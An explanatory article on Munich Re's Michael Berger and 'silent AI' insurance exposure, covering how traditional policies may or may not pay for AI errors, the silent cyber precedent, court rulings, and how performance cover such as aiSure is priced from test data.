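# Michael Berger on silent AI exposure and the gaps in traditional insurance policies

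## Who Michael Berger is and what he means by silent AI

Michael Berger is an insurance specialist at Munich Re, a German company that insures businesses and reinsures other insurers, taking on part of their risks for part of their premiums. He has led its Insure AI team, which sells insurance against mistakes made by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since early 2024 he has argued, in interviews and at conferences, that ordinary business policies cover some losses from those mistakes without mentioning AI, and leave other losses uncovered. An insurer may therefore owe money for AI mistakes it never decided to insure, and a company that relies on AI may not know whether its insurer would pay.

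People already sue over AI, so the uncertainty could become expensive. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024), a coverage analysis from Berger's team that does not name him as an author, counted 137 lawsuits in a George Washington University database as of February 2024. They included cases about injuries involving Tesla's Autopilot, biased housing decisions, and the use of copyrighted work to train models. Most of the cases were still open and some were only loosely about AI, so the count is of little use for estimating what insurers will pay.

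Berger came to the subject from finance. According to Mplify's short biography, *Michael Berger*, he designed corporate insurance and reinsurance deals for Munich Re in Munich and London before moving to Palo Alto, California, in 2016. He holds a doctorate in finance and a master's in business administration from the Bundeswehr University Munich, a master's in information and data science from Berkeley, and a master's in philosophy from the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024), he said that his team had insured AI errors since 2018 and was split evenly between the United States and Munich. The team sells performance cover, which pays when a model's measured errors exceed an agreed threshold, whether or not anyone was negligent.

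Who leads the team now is less clear. Munich Re's podcast *Innovative coverage for AI solutions* introduces Berger as Head of Insure AI, and the programme of the National Insurance Conference of Canada, NICC (2025), lists him as Head of AI Insurance in September 2025. But *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, an undated interview on Munich Re's website, gives the title Head of Insure AI to Michael von Gablenz, who, like Berger, works in Palo Alto and has worked on AI risk since 2018. MSNBC's *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer* also calls von Gablenz the head of Munich Re's AI insurance division. The Munich Re interview does not mention Berger, but von Gablenz takes a similar line in it, warning that traditional policies "don't always address these exposures".

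### How an insurer tests a claim against a policy

An insurance policy's coverage depends on its wording. *Mind the Gap* identifies the trigger, the insuring agreement and the exclusions as the parts of the contract that matter most for an AI loss.

A policy's trigger is the event that makes a payment possible. For general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims by others, chiefly for injury and property damage, Munich Re says the trigger is a legal claim against the policyholder. For cyber insurance, which covers losses from attacks on, or failures of, computer systems and data, the trigger can be a specific event such as an attack. Where the trigger is an "occurrence", AI makes it hard to decide when that occurrence happened. The date could be the day the company first used the model or the day somebody noticed the damage. Those days may fall in different policy years,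 and the company may have changed insurers in between.

Once something has triggered the policy, the insurer turns to the insuring agreement, where it promises to pay for certain kinds of loss. A general liability insurer promises to pay for physical harm to other people and their property, so a customer who has only lost money will often get nothing. Finally, the insurer checks the exclusions, which remove kinds of loss that the insuring agreement would otherwise include, such as harm from intentional acts or war. A claim has to get through all three stages, and a court may have to settle disagreements between insurer and policyholder over the wording.

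Policies also differ in how they describe the causes of loss. A named-peril policy covers damage only from the causes it lists, such as fire or theft. An open-peril, or "all-risks", policy covers damage from any cause it does not exclude. Silent AI follows almost automatically from the open-peril form. If no exclusion mentions AI, the policy covers losses caused by AI, as long as they are of a kind that the insuring agreement includes. *Mind the Gap* drew this inference in 2024 for open-peril policies in general, because insurers had not yet begun to exclude AI. Some insurers have since done so, and the inference no longer holds for their policies.

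A named-peril policy can also cover AI losses, though less obviously. If the policy lists fire, it will generally cover a fire whatever the cause, even if a faulty control program started it.

In one such scenario from Munich Re, a chemical company lets an AI system adjust a manufacturing process. The system performs badly, pushes the process past its safety limits and sets off a runaway reaction. The resulting fire damages the plant and injures employees and bystanders. If the bystanders sue, the company's general liability insurer pays unless an exclusion applies, because the policy's insuring agreement includes bodily injury. The property insurer would probably pay for the damage to the plant, and the workers' compensation insurer for the injured employees. Each insurer could have set its premium without knowing that software was running the reaction. If a single insurer had sold all three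 policies, one AI error would expose it to the limits of all three.

The chemical company in this case has silent AI cover, which is cover for AI-caused losses under a policy that neither includes nor excludes AI by name. Insurers call the risk this creates for them silent AI exposure. Under affirmative cover, by contrast, the policy expressly covers AI losses. Silent cover does not guarantee payment, since an AI loss still has to meet the same conditions as any other loss.

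Silent exposure does not necessarily cost insurers money. Munich Re concedes in a footnote that AI frequently makes losses under existing policies rarer or less severe, for instance when sensors warn an owner that a machine needs repair. An insurer that ignores AI could be charging some customers too little and others too much, and it has no way of telling which.

### The silent cyber precedent

The phrase "silent AI" is adapted from "silent cyber", which meant losses from cyber events under policies, such as property insurance, that did not mention them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) traces the concept of silent cyber to NotPetya, the malware that disabled computers at companies around the world in 2017.

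British authorities then pushed insurers to make clear whether their policies covered cyber losses. On 30 January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, wrote that it expected every insurer to have a plan for reducing its unintended cyber exposure. On 4 July Lloyd's of London, a market in which syndicates of underwriters sell insurance, went further, announcing in the market bulletin *Providing clarity for Lloyd’s customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) that every policy must either exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them.

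The order first applied to policies beginning on or after 1 January 2020 that covered first-party property damage, meaning damage to the policyholder's own property. This stage included nineteen classes of business, from nuclear plants and cargo to fine art and livestock. Lloyd's put off liability insurance and treaty reinsurance, in which a reinsurer shares a whole portfolio of an insurer's policies, to two further phases in 2020 and 2021. In November 2019 the Lloyd's Market Association, the underwriters' trade body, published *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses*, a set of model clauses that underwriters could use, with an endorsement and an exclusion for each of the two kinds of policy.

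Two details of the bulletin are relevant to AI. Dunn applied the rule to both all-risks and named-peril policies, so Lloyd's evidently did not trust a list of perils to exclude cyber losses. Where local law prevented an insurer from changing its wording, Lloyd's told it to assume that the policy covered cyber losses when it added up its exposure. Lloyd's presented the rule as a way to give customers clarity, but this instruction also made insurers account for claims they might have to pay.

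Underwriters could comply with the rule either by covering cyber losses in a property policy or by excluding them all. Munich Re writes in *Mind the Gap* that insurers widely added cyber exclusions to traditional policies, which hastened the sale of separate cyber insurance. *Mind the Gap* predicts the same for AI. Munich Re has an interest in that forecast because it already sells separate AI insurance and would gain customers if other insurers stopped covering AI losses.

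Leung and colleagues also identify a weak point in the comparison with cyber. Silent cyber disputes are usually about whether a cyber event was involved in an ordinary loss. With AI, it is often harder to state what role the technology played. It may have caused the loss, been the tool somebody used to cause it, been the product that failed, or been part of the background. In the case of the chemical fire, one lawyer could blame the AI system, and another could blame the engineers who let it run without a fixed temperature limit. Whether a clause about losses "caused by AI" applied would depend on which lawyer the court believed. An insurer that wants its policies to address AI explicitly therefore has to decide how much AI involvement is enough for a clause to apply. A bare instruction to include or exclude, like the one from Lloyd's, would leave that decision to whoever drafts the clause.

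### How Berger's statement of the problem developed

In an interview published by Risk & Insurance on 3 March 2024, Berger said it was hard to tell which lines of insurance AI losses would fall under, because AI "can touch on almost every line". He said that insurers and their customers clearly intend cyber insurance to pay when a cyberattack shuts down a company's AI model and the company loses business. Other AI liabilities may fall under a traditional policy silently, which he said could be "by design" or an oversight. Either way, he wanted underwriters to ask whether the risk belonged in that policy and whether the price should change.

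Berger's definition of silent AI includes silence "by design", where an insurer leaves AI out of its wording on purpose. An insurer might do this because it regards AI as one more tool that a policyholder can use carelessly, and it may already have allowed for AI in its premiums. An insurer that never thought about AI cannot have done so, although the two policies might read identically. Leung and colleagues define silent-AI exposure more narrowly, by whether the policy clearly contemplated AI, which directs attention to cases where insurers overlooked it. Berger's definition is more practical for policyholders, who can read the wording but cannot see what the underwriter had in mind. However, if used to measure how badly insurers have misjudged their risks, it will give too high a figure, because it also counts those who left AI out deliberately.

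Later that month, in an interview with Willard (2024), *AI brings systematic accumulation risk potential towards portfolios*, Berger described "silent AI exposure" as a concern alongside outright gaps in cover. He said existing policies might cover an AI loss in part, or might not address it. He suggested that the industry could sell one bundled product that made clear which AI liabilities it covered.

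He also told Willard why insurers should worry about total losses as well as single claims. Many companies may use the same model for similar work, or build their own applications on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model. A flaw in that model could then cause losses at many companies at once, which insurers call accumulation. This is harder to manage when policies are silent on AI, because an insurer that does not know which of its policies would pay for AI errors cannot work out how much one faulty model might cost it.

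Berger put the matter to insurers most directly on 18 September 2025, on a panel called "Underwriting The Future" at the National Insurance Conference of Canada. Urosevic reports in *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve* that Berger compared silent AI with silent cyber and said the question was now how much AI risk insurers were covering in their existing products and how much they wanted to cover. To answer the first part, an insurer would have to read its own policy wordings closely and find out which of its customers use AI, and for what. The second part is a choice about which risks to accept and at what price.

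Berger told the conference that some insurers were filing exclusions for general liability and related policies in the United States, while others were launching dedicated AI products. He no longer spoke, at least in Urosevic's account, of a single bundled product as the remedy. He expected insurers to sort AI risks one by one, keeping some within existing policies, excluding others and insuring the rest through separate AI policies. This position is more moderate than the comparison with cyber might suggest, because traditional policies could still cover some AI losses, provided that insurers do so knowingly. Cyber insurance offered a precedent for clarifying policy wordings, but he insisted that errors in AI output "are not cybersecurity risks" and called for people who could measure how often a model goes wrong.

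In 2024, *Mind the Gap* described the question of how existing policies protect companies when AI goes wrong as "still unanswered". Munich Re wrote that the question "remains unanswered" for a client seminar on 14 October 2026, which listed silent AI exposures among its topics.

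## Which AI losses existing policies cover and which they miss

In *Mind the Gap*, Berger's team thought ordinary US policies in 2024 would probably cover injury and property damage caused by AI. It was unsure whether they would cover copyright infringement and regulators' fines, and thought they gave too little protection against discrimination and pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or property damage.

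Munich Re worked mainly from hypothetical accidents because most of the AI lawsuits it had counted were still open. It warned that policy wordings differ between insurers and that the few earlier analyses, by brokers and one other insurer, had contradicted each other. Its three groups are educated guesses about typical policies, and some now look more accurate than others.

In March 2024, Berger described two gaps to Willard, both among the losses his team considered underinsured. In the first, a bank uses AI to extract information from documents, but the AI makes too many errors and the bank has to pay people to redo the work. This is a first-party loss because the bank itself suffers it. Liability insurance cannot cover it, since it deals only with claims by others. In the second, an AI system sets credit card limits and discriminates against some applicants. This is a third-party loss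 because the applicants would claim it from the bank.

### Injury and property damage

General liability insurance is the policy most likely to pay when a company's AI hurts a member of the public. It does not cover every injury, because these policies require an "occurrence", which they typically define as an accident, according to *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A driverless taxi that runs somebody over would normally meet that test. Damage to a company's own premises falls under its property insurance. In one of Munich Re's scenarios, a pipe bursts, an AI leak sensor fails to detect it, and water ruins the building. The property insurer pays for the damage, and the building's manager may then seek compensation from the company that supplied the sensor.

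That supplier is in a worse position than its customer. Munich Re says many general liability policies exclude injury and property damage arising from the sale or licensing of software. The supplier probably also has tech errors and omissions insurance, which is professional indemnity insurance for technology firms, but those policies typically exclude injury and property damage too, so neither policy may cover physical harm caused by its software. Barnes & Thornburg add that "bodily injury" in errors and omissions policies typically includes emotional distress, so the exclusion could also apply to a claim that a chatbot damaged a user's mental health. Munich Re's first group is therefore a better guide for companies that use AI than for companies that sell it.

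Existing policies also cover lost data poorly. Under the standard US general liability form, electronic data is not tangible property, so if an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the loss probably doesn't count as "property damage."

### Copyright, fines and discrimination

In Munich Re's example of the copyright problem, a plumber asks an image generator for two Italian plumbers as a mascot. He gets something close to Super Mario and paints it on his car, and Nintendo sues him. Munich Re says the second part of a general liability policy, for "personal and advertising injury", covers inadvertent copyright infringement. But the standard form covers copyright infringement only in the policyholder's advertising, and it excludes trademark claims, which Nintendo would probably add.

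Other policies might help him, if he had bought them. Munich Re thinks cyber policies and tech errors and omissions policies could cover copyright claims, but not patent claims. Mondaq's *Judge Applies Well-Established Rules of Policy Interpretation* reports a ruling of 10 February 2026 that gives policyholders some encouragement, though the case did not involve AI. An estate agency had used an architect's drawings to market a home, and its errors and omissions insurer refused to defend it, citing an exclusion for "improper use" of property. The judge read the exclusion narrowly and held that the insurer had to defend the agency.

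Whether the plumber is covered also depends on when he last renewed his policy, because some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses since Munich Re wrote. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes optional exclusions for generative AI that the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced in January 2026. ISO drafts the forms that most US general liability insurers build on. An insurer that attaches the broadest of these exclusions would owe the plumber nothing under either part of the policy. It might still have to pay for a fire started by an AI system that controls a chemical process, since such a system may not count as generative. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, insurers have also begun to add AI exclusions and lower payment limits to cyber policies, professional indemnity policies, and directors' and officers' (D&O) policies, which cover claims against a company's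 managers.

Whether insurance can cover a fine is uncertain. Most US states forbid insurers to pay fines meant to punish, but a payment that compensates victims may be insurable, and courts decide case by case which kind a given payment is. New AI insurance would not remove this uncertainty, because the same state laws would apply to it.

Discrimination is a clearer gap. Munich Re says that general liability, cyber and tech errors and omissions policies all exclude it. Employment practices insurance covers discrimination against staff and job applicants, so it would suit a case like that of the tutoring company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US regulator's claim that its hiring software rejected older applicants. Some of these policies also cover discrimination against customers, which would include Berger's credit card applicants. But Munich Re considers the risk underinsured because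 most companies that use or supply AI do not routinely buy this insurance. Brokers could therefore narrow part of the gap by selling these companies existing policies.

### Professional indemnity, cyber insurance and the meaning of "failure"

A professional indemnity insurer pays when a client claims that a professional service was faulty. An accountant who passes on bad tax advice from an AI system would probably be covered, since the client's complaint is the same whether a person or an AI drafted the advice. Tech errors and omissions policies and cyber policies can be harder to claim on. Munich Re says that they require the "failure" of a technology product or service, which it interprets strictly to mean mistakes so severe or so frequent that using the AI becomes pointless. Self-driving cars that cannot find their lane in the rain would qualify, but an otherwise reliable chatbot that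 "hallucinates every now and then" probably would not.

The reasoning is that a language model makes some errors even when it is working normally. A company that buys a mostly reliable chatbot and gets one has received what it paid for, but it can still owe money for a single wrong answer. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to reimburse a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, although the chatbot had also displayed a link to the correct policy. Munich Re interprets the case as one where the airline was liable for an error even though the chatbot had not malfunctioned.

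Munich Re has identified a likely dispute here, but it is too confident about who would win. Policyholders can argue that a chatbot that invents a discount has failed "to perform as intended", the phrase Munich Re quotes, because the airline did not intend it to do that. Courts also tend to interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. And a policy that covers negligent mistakes in a service may not require a technology failure at all.

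Cyber insurance leaves a wider gap, because it is built around breaches, attacks and outages. In another Munich Re scenario, a carmaker uses AI to adjust axles, the AI's accuracy declines, and the company halts production for weeks while it retrains the model. The cause might be model drift, a rise in errors because the input data has changed since training. The carmaker loses revenue, but its property insurer can point out that nothing on the premises is damaged, and its cyber insurer can say that there was no breach or outage. The carmaker might recover something from the AI supplier, and indirectly from the supplier's insurer, but only by proving that the supplier breached a legal duty.

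### Product liability and recalls

Product liability insurance pays when a defective product harms somebody, so an AI company can rely on it only if its AI is a product. A warehouse robot clearly is, but a model that customers pay monthly to use online looks more like a service. Munich Re wrote in 2024 that the question was undecided.

Whether AI models count as products also affects how easily victims can win. The maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, whereas a victim who sues over a service usually has to prove negligence. If US courts decided that AI models were products, more AI companies could turn to their product liability insurers, and more victims would have claims for those insurers to pay. That would close one gap in cover but increase insurers' silent exposure. Product liability in the EU is already expanding to include software, according to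 Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an April 2026 guide for corporate insurance buyers.

Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* is wrong to say that a general liability policy will usually cover a product recall. The standard US general liability form has an exclusion, "Recall of Products, Work or Impaired Property", for the cost of withdrawing, inspecting, repairing or replacing a product because of a known or suspected defect. The paper's example is a carmaker that must recall a batch of cars sold with faulty axles, a cost it says many product liability policies might also exclude. One page before that example, the paper itself lists recall losses among common exclusions. If a faulty axle caused a crash, the insurer might well pay the injured driver, but the recall of the other cars would be an underinsured loss unless the carmaker had separate recall insurance.

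### The bank that replaced its valuers

Munich Re's main example of pure economic loss is a bank that uses AI instead of outside valuers to decide what a home is worth before lending against it. The paper gives no figures, so the ones here are invented.

Suppose the AI values a home at $500,000 when it is really worth $350,000. The bank lends 80% of the valuation, or $400,000. The borrower becomes insolvent before repaying any of the loan, and the bank sells the home for $350,000. Leaving aside interest and the costs of sale, it has lost $50,000. With a correct valuation it would have lent $280,000 and recovered all of it, so the AI's error accounts for the whole loss. (Munich Re describes the loss as the full difference between the two valuations, here $150,000, but that would be right only if the bank had lent the entire $500,000.)

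If a human valuer had made the same error, the bank could have sued the valuer for negligence, which should not be hard to prove when the valuation is more than 40% too high. The valuer's professional indemnity insurer would then have paid the $50,000, less any deductible.

A bank that values homes with its own AI has no valuer to sue. Its professional indemnity policy covers claims that others make against the bank, and nobody is making one here. No property is damaged and no computer has been breached, so the property and cyber insurers owe nothing either. If the bank rents the model from a supplier, it can try to sue the supplier, but the contract may limit the supplier's liability, or the supplier may never have promised accuracy on any single home.

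The losses could also add up, because one model may repeatedly overvalue the same kind of home, while different valuers would err in both directions. A hundred such loans in default would cost this bank $5 million.

The example is sound, though it slightly overstates how well the bank was protected before. The valuer's insurer paid only for negligence, so the bank bore the cost of careful valuations that turned out wrong. The bank also paid for the valuer's insurance indirectly, through the fee. By switching to AI, it saves the fee but takes on the risk that the insurer used to cover, which may be worthwhile if the model is accurate. Munich Re argues that a bank could make this switch without noticing the added risk.

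### Chubb's case for existing policies

Chubb, a large international insurer, sees AI mainly as something that makes familiar losses worse, and its guide describes AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils rather than a separate niche". Companies already buy insurance for privacy breaches, such as a chatbot leaking personal information, and for fraud, such as a payroll fraud carried out with a deepfaked voice.

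The argument is strong because liability policies mostly describe harms, and a machine can cause the same harm as an employee. A customer who acts on bad advice has the same complaint either way, and courts have long experience deciding whether a company took reasonable care. With separate AI insurance, insurers would have to establish whether AI caused the loss, even in claims they can now settle without doing so. Chubb's guide covers twenty AI incidents, from biased hiring to outages at an AI supplier, and suggests a policy that might apply first to each.

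The guide differs from Munich Re's account in places. It says tech errors and omissions or professional indemnity insurance should respond first when an AI system gives a customer wrong instructions, and it does not say the technology must have "failed". Berger said other policies would not cover unfair credit decisions, but the guide suggests tech errors and omissions or general liability insurance might, though cover varies and some policies exclude pricing decisions.

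However, Chubb does little to close the gap in cover for first-party losses. Nearly all the incidents it describes involve an attack, a fraud, an outage or a third-party claim. The one closest to the bank's is a finance tool that pays the wrong recipient, and Chubb concedes that many crime policies "do not cover pure error". It also tells buyers to assume AI may make their cover ambiguous, and says many disputes arise because nobody is sure which policy should pay first.

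Chubb's list is most reassuring for a company that has bought all the policies on it. Covering its twenty incidents takes cyber, crime, media, employment practices, D&O and errors and omissions insurance, among others. Munich Re warns that small and medium-sized firms often lack some of these policies, citing a restaurant that uses AI to design its flyers and has no media liability policy. Both insurers have a commercial interest in their positions, since Chubb largely sells the policies it says will respond, and Munich Re's Insure AI team sells performance cover for the losses it says those policies miss.

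### Claims so far

In *AI Risk* (2026), the German insurer Allianz reported that AI claims were still "relatively calm". It had few confirmed AI losses, and AI would not have ranked among the most significant causes of loss on claims data alone. It also described many incidents in which AI probably played a part but nobody could prove it.

In a press release of 19 November 2026, which appeared as LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), Allianz's business insurance arm said it was tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, but that AI was still outside the top twenty causes of loss for commercial insurers. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes some of the cases. In one, the victim of a truck crash alleged that a driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in its blind spot. In another, a large retailer lost the platform on which it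 ran AI forecasting and warehouse software, and its staff, working on paper, picked the wrong products. Allianz concluded that dependence on AI had contributed more to that loss than the outage itself, which AI had not caused.

Investors are also filing more AI-related securities class actions in the US, with seven in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. Many accuse companies of exaggerating what their AI could do. Munich Re had predicted that D&O insurance would probably cover such cases.

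This evidence broadly supports Chubb's guide on where claims appear, since insurers are recording AI losses under cyber, D&O, product liability and crime insurance. It is much less useful for judging whether those policies are enough, because insurers' data contain only the losses that somebody claimed for. The bank with the overvalued homes would probably never file a claim, so its $5 million loss would be missing from Allianz's figures. Insurers would see few AI claims if AI rarely caused losses, but also if it often caused losses that no policy covered.

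Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026) reports on a survey by the broker Gallagher, in which one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and that insurance had fully covered just over half of those losses. The sizeable share not fully covered favours Berger's argument. But deductibles and limits also reduce payouts, and the figures rely on professionals' recollections, so the survey cannot show how much of the shortfall was due to AI.

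### Court rulings

No US court appears to have decided whether a traditional policy covers a loss caused by an AI system's own error. The closest cases concern the duty to defend, which is an insurer's promise to pay for the policyholder's lawyers. That duty usually applies if the policy could possibly cover the claim.

In *Citizens Insurance Company of America v. Wynndalco Enterprises, LLC* (2023), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a business liability insurer had to defend a reseller of Clearview AI's facial recognition software against privacy lawsuits. The judges were interpreting an exclusion for violations of statutes, and the technology did not affect the result. Six months later, an Illinois state court rejected their reasoning in a case about employees' fingerprints (Simpson Thacher, *Illinois Appellate Court Rejects Seventh Circuit's Reasoning*, 2024), so policyholders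 cannot safely rely on the earlier decision.

A ruling against Meta in early 2026 may matter more. Thousands of lawsuits accuse the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked. The Delaware Superior Court, applying California law, ruled that Meta's general liability insurers did not have to defend it, because Meta had deliberately chosen the designs and so the alleged harm was not an accident. Carlton Fields' *No Accident, No Duty to Defend* notes that the court considered it irrelevant whether Meta had meant to hurt anyone. The decision was open to appeal. Barnes & Thornburg object that most courts accept a deliberate act as an "occurrence" if its result was unexpected, and they see no reason to treat software design differently from the design of any other product.

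If other courts follow the Delaware judge, the makers of chatbots designed to hold users' attention could lose cover that Munich Re classed as likely. The ruling is less threatening to the chemical company whose AI starts a fire, because overheating was not part of the design. A similar dispute between Google and the insurer AIG will probably continue in California. Santiago (2026), in *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California*, reports that a Delaware court paused AIG's case in favour of one Google had filed in California 16 days earlier.

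McGinnis Lochridge's *The Silent Line* (2026), a law firm's briefing, also mentions several disputes over whether older general liability and errors and omissions policies oblige insurers to defend cases about automated decisions, though it names none. Texas courts decide the duty to defend from the policy and the plaintiff's written allegations, so the briefing observes that much may depend on how the plaintiff describes the AI. An allegation that a company used its software carelessly is ordinary negligence, but an allegation that the software acted on its own may give the insurer an argument for refusing to defend.

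## Berger's case for dedicated AI insurance

Berger told Risk & Insurance in 2024 that every AI system works by probabilities, so even a perfectly built model will sometimes be wrong. A company can therefore lose money through an AI error even when nobody is at fault. Liability insurance is poorly suited to such losses because it usually requires a legal claim, and many claims require proof of negligence. Berger concludes that the risk of error is a gap in existing cover, and he wants a separate product that pays when a model performs badly "regardless of what the underlying reason is".

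All models make errors, but a predictable error rate is more of a running cost than a risk. A bank that expects its model to misread 4% of its documents can budget for correcting them, but it has more trouble budgeting for a year in which the model misreads 6%. Berger's colleague Jascha Prosiegel made this distinction in a talk to actuaries. Prosiegel (2023) says in *Insuring AI* that the product covers "the risk of errors above expectation", much as a reinsurer covers the risk that another insurer's claims will be higher than expected. Berger also traces the idea to reinsurance in Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*.

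Berger's argument depends less on negligence than he suggests. The bank that replaced its valuers with AI would still have been uninsured if its own staff had been careless. Negligence matters more when a company buys a model from a supplier, because a careful supplier may owe its customer nothing.

### How aiSure works

Munich Re launched its performance cover, aiSure, at the end of 2018. It "found few takers" at first (Banham, 2022, *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*), but business picked up and Munich Re formed a dedicated team in 2021.

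*Insuring Generative AI*, a Munich Re paper from Berger's team, describes three types of AI insurance. The first backs a supplier's guarantee to its customers, for example that a fraud detection model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. The second covers a company's own losses from a model it uses, such as a carmaker's AI for final quality checks. The third covers lawsuits, for example against a university whose AI discriminates against some applicants.

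The supplier's version uses a contract to avoid the problem of negligence. Once a supplier has promised a certain accuracy, it owes its customers money if it misses the target, even if it was careful. *aiSure™*, Munich Re's sales page for the product, gives the example of Barker, a company that uses AI to value luxury goods used as loan collateral. Barker promises to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re insures that promise. A mortgage bank could recover much of the protection it lost when it stopped using human valuers if it found a supplier willing to make the same promise about homes.

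Before insuring a model, Berger's team examines how the developer collects and labels data, trains and tests the model, and monitors and retrains it. Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*, which summarises a podcast interview with Berger, says the team then estimates how likely each possible error rate is. The evidence Prosiegel lists includes stress tests and how much the model's performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. The insurer and the client use the estimate to agree on a threshold and on which uses the guarantee covers. More robust models get lower premiums.

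If the errors pass the threshold, the payment depends on the size of the shortfall. Berger told Emerj that this helps deter clients from exaggerating a failure. One client's model scanned social media for harmful posts, such as offers of weapons or drugs. If the model performed worse than promised, the platform would need more human moderators, and the guarantee would compensate it for the extra work.

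### Two claims, and some reasons to refuse cover

Berger described two kinds of claim to Risk & Insurance. In the first, a model for detecting financial fraud received more difficult cases than its training data had contained, and its performance dropped. He attributed this to chance. In the second, the relation between a model's inputs and the correct outputs changed, and the client's monitoring and retraining did not catch up quickly enough. The client took a couple of months to restore the model's performance and lost money in the meantime because its automated decisions were wrong more often than expected.

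Berger said his team had not really seen a loss caused by a data scientist's mistake. The second kind of claim makes this debatable, since a lawyer could call slow monitoring careless. Performance cover pays whether or not the developer was careless, so nobody has to argue the point. These developers had all passed Munich Re's review, however, so their record cannot show how often careless developers cause losses elsewhere.

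Munich Re will not insure every model. Berger told Willard that a model is uninsurable if its tests are not statistically robust enough to estimate the probability of error. For copyright infringement, he required developers to modify the generative model with techniques that let the insurer estimate how often the model's output will resemble protected work.

*Insuring Generative AI* adds stricter conditions for hallucinations. The developer should test the model on one specified task, with inputs that represent its real use, and define clearly what counts as a false answer. Munich Re considers it "nearly impossible" to set one accurate threshold for a model with many different uses.

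The same paper proposes special terms for applications built on another company's foundation model. If that model deteriorates, the insurer could change the threshold, charge more or pause the cover. Allowing a pause would greatly weaken the product, because an insurer that expects a model to get worse could withdraw just before the client needs the cover.

### One product for several liabilities

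Berger also wanted to insure liabilities such as discrimination and copyright infringement. He thought the bundled product he proposed to Willard would deal with both the gaps and the silent exposure.

His team could price some of these liabilities by translating them into error rates. For discrimination, the insurer and client would choose a measure of fairness, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates for a credit card. They would agree on the largest acceptable difference and treat anything above it as an error. Munich Re could then use the pricing methods it had developed for ordinary errors.

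Courts, however, do not have to use the same measure. Munich Re acknowledges that some measures of fairness are mutually exclusive, that they do not necessarily match legal definitions of discrimination, and that a model's owner can lose a lawsuit even if the model does well on the agreed measure. A bundled policy that paid according to the measure would leave the client exposed to some lawsuits. If it covered the lawsuits themselves, the insurer could not price it from the model's error rate alone. Munich Re hoped to move towards full liability insurance as courts settled the law. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it now offers companies a policy for copyright lawsuits over AI output, including their legal costs.

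A bundled product alone would not end silent cover either. A company that bought one might still have a general liability policy that did not mention AI, and each insurer could then argue that the other should pay first. To end silent cover, other insurers would have to rewrite their policies too.

### Pricing from test data

Insurers usually set premiums using past claims, but AI has produced few. Developers already test their models on data they kept out of training. At the Canadian conference in 2025, Berger argued that if these tests are statistically robust, insurers can use the results to infer how errors are distributed and "price risk without waiting for claims to materialize", according to Urosevic's report.

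In an example with invented figures, a model that reads loan documents makes 80 errors in 2,000 tests, a rate of 4%. The policy covers the next 10,000 documents and pays $200 for each error beyond the first 500, a rate of 5%.

The insurer expects 400 errors, but 2,000 tests give only an estimate of the true error rate. The standard error of that estimate is 0.44 percentage points, or about 44 errors in 10,000 documents. Even if the insurer knew the true rate, the total would still vary by chance by about 20 errors. Together these give a standard deviation of √(44² + 20²), or about 48 errors. The threshold is 100 errors above the expected number, or 2.08 standard deviations, so the chance of exceeding it is about 2%.

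Most breaches would be small. Under a normal distribution with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ, the expected number of errors above the threshold is 48 × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], or about 0.325. At $200 each, the expected payment is about $65, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the limited number of tests. If the insurer knew the true rate was exactly 4%, and errors were independent, the chance of more than 500 errors would be below one in a million. If the developer had run only 500 tests and found 20 errors, the estimated rate would still be 4%, but the expected payment would rise to roughly $1,200. It therefore makes sense for Berger to insist on good testing and to claim that insurers can use test data to set a price.

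If the documents change and the true error rate drifts to 6%, the model makes about 600 errors, and the insurer pays for 100 of them, or $20,000. That is about 300 times the expected payment without drift. If the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance of such a drift, the expected payment is about $260. At 10%, it is about $2,060. The insurer cannot use the 2,000 tests to choose between these two estimates, because the developer ran all of them before the change.

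Drift therefore has the largest effect on the price, and an insurer can learn little about it from test data. Berger is right that an insurer can start without a claims history, but it needs other evidence, such as records of how similar models' performance has changed over time or how quickly the client retrains. Munich Re uses historical performance data, and Berger's team reviews monitoring and retraining for this reason. A new model has no such history, so the premium must depend heavily on the underwriter's judgement.

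The calculation also makes it less likely that Berger's fraud claim was pure chance, because luck alone rarely moves an error rate far across thousands of independent cases. But fraud cases may not be independent, since one gang can try the same trick hundreds of times. Munich Re also warns on its sales page that an AI system will repeat a mistake until somebody corrects it. Such clusters of errors would make the $65 too low.

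Urosevic reports that Berger acknowledged something similar in Canada, saying that standard assumptions such as the law of large numbers do not hold for AI errors. Taken literally, that would undermine his own method, which relies on the same law to estimate a model's error rate from a large test. His claim is more defensible if he meant that errors are often related, so an insurer cannot count on them to average out.

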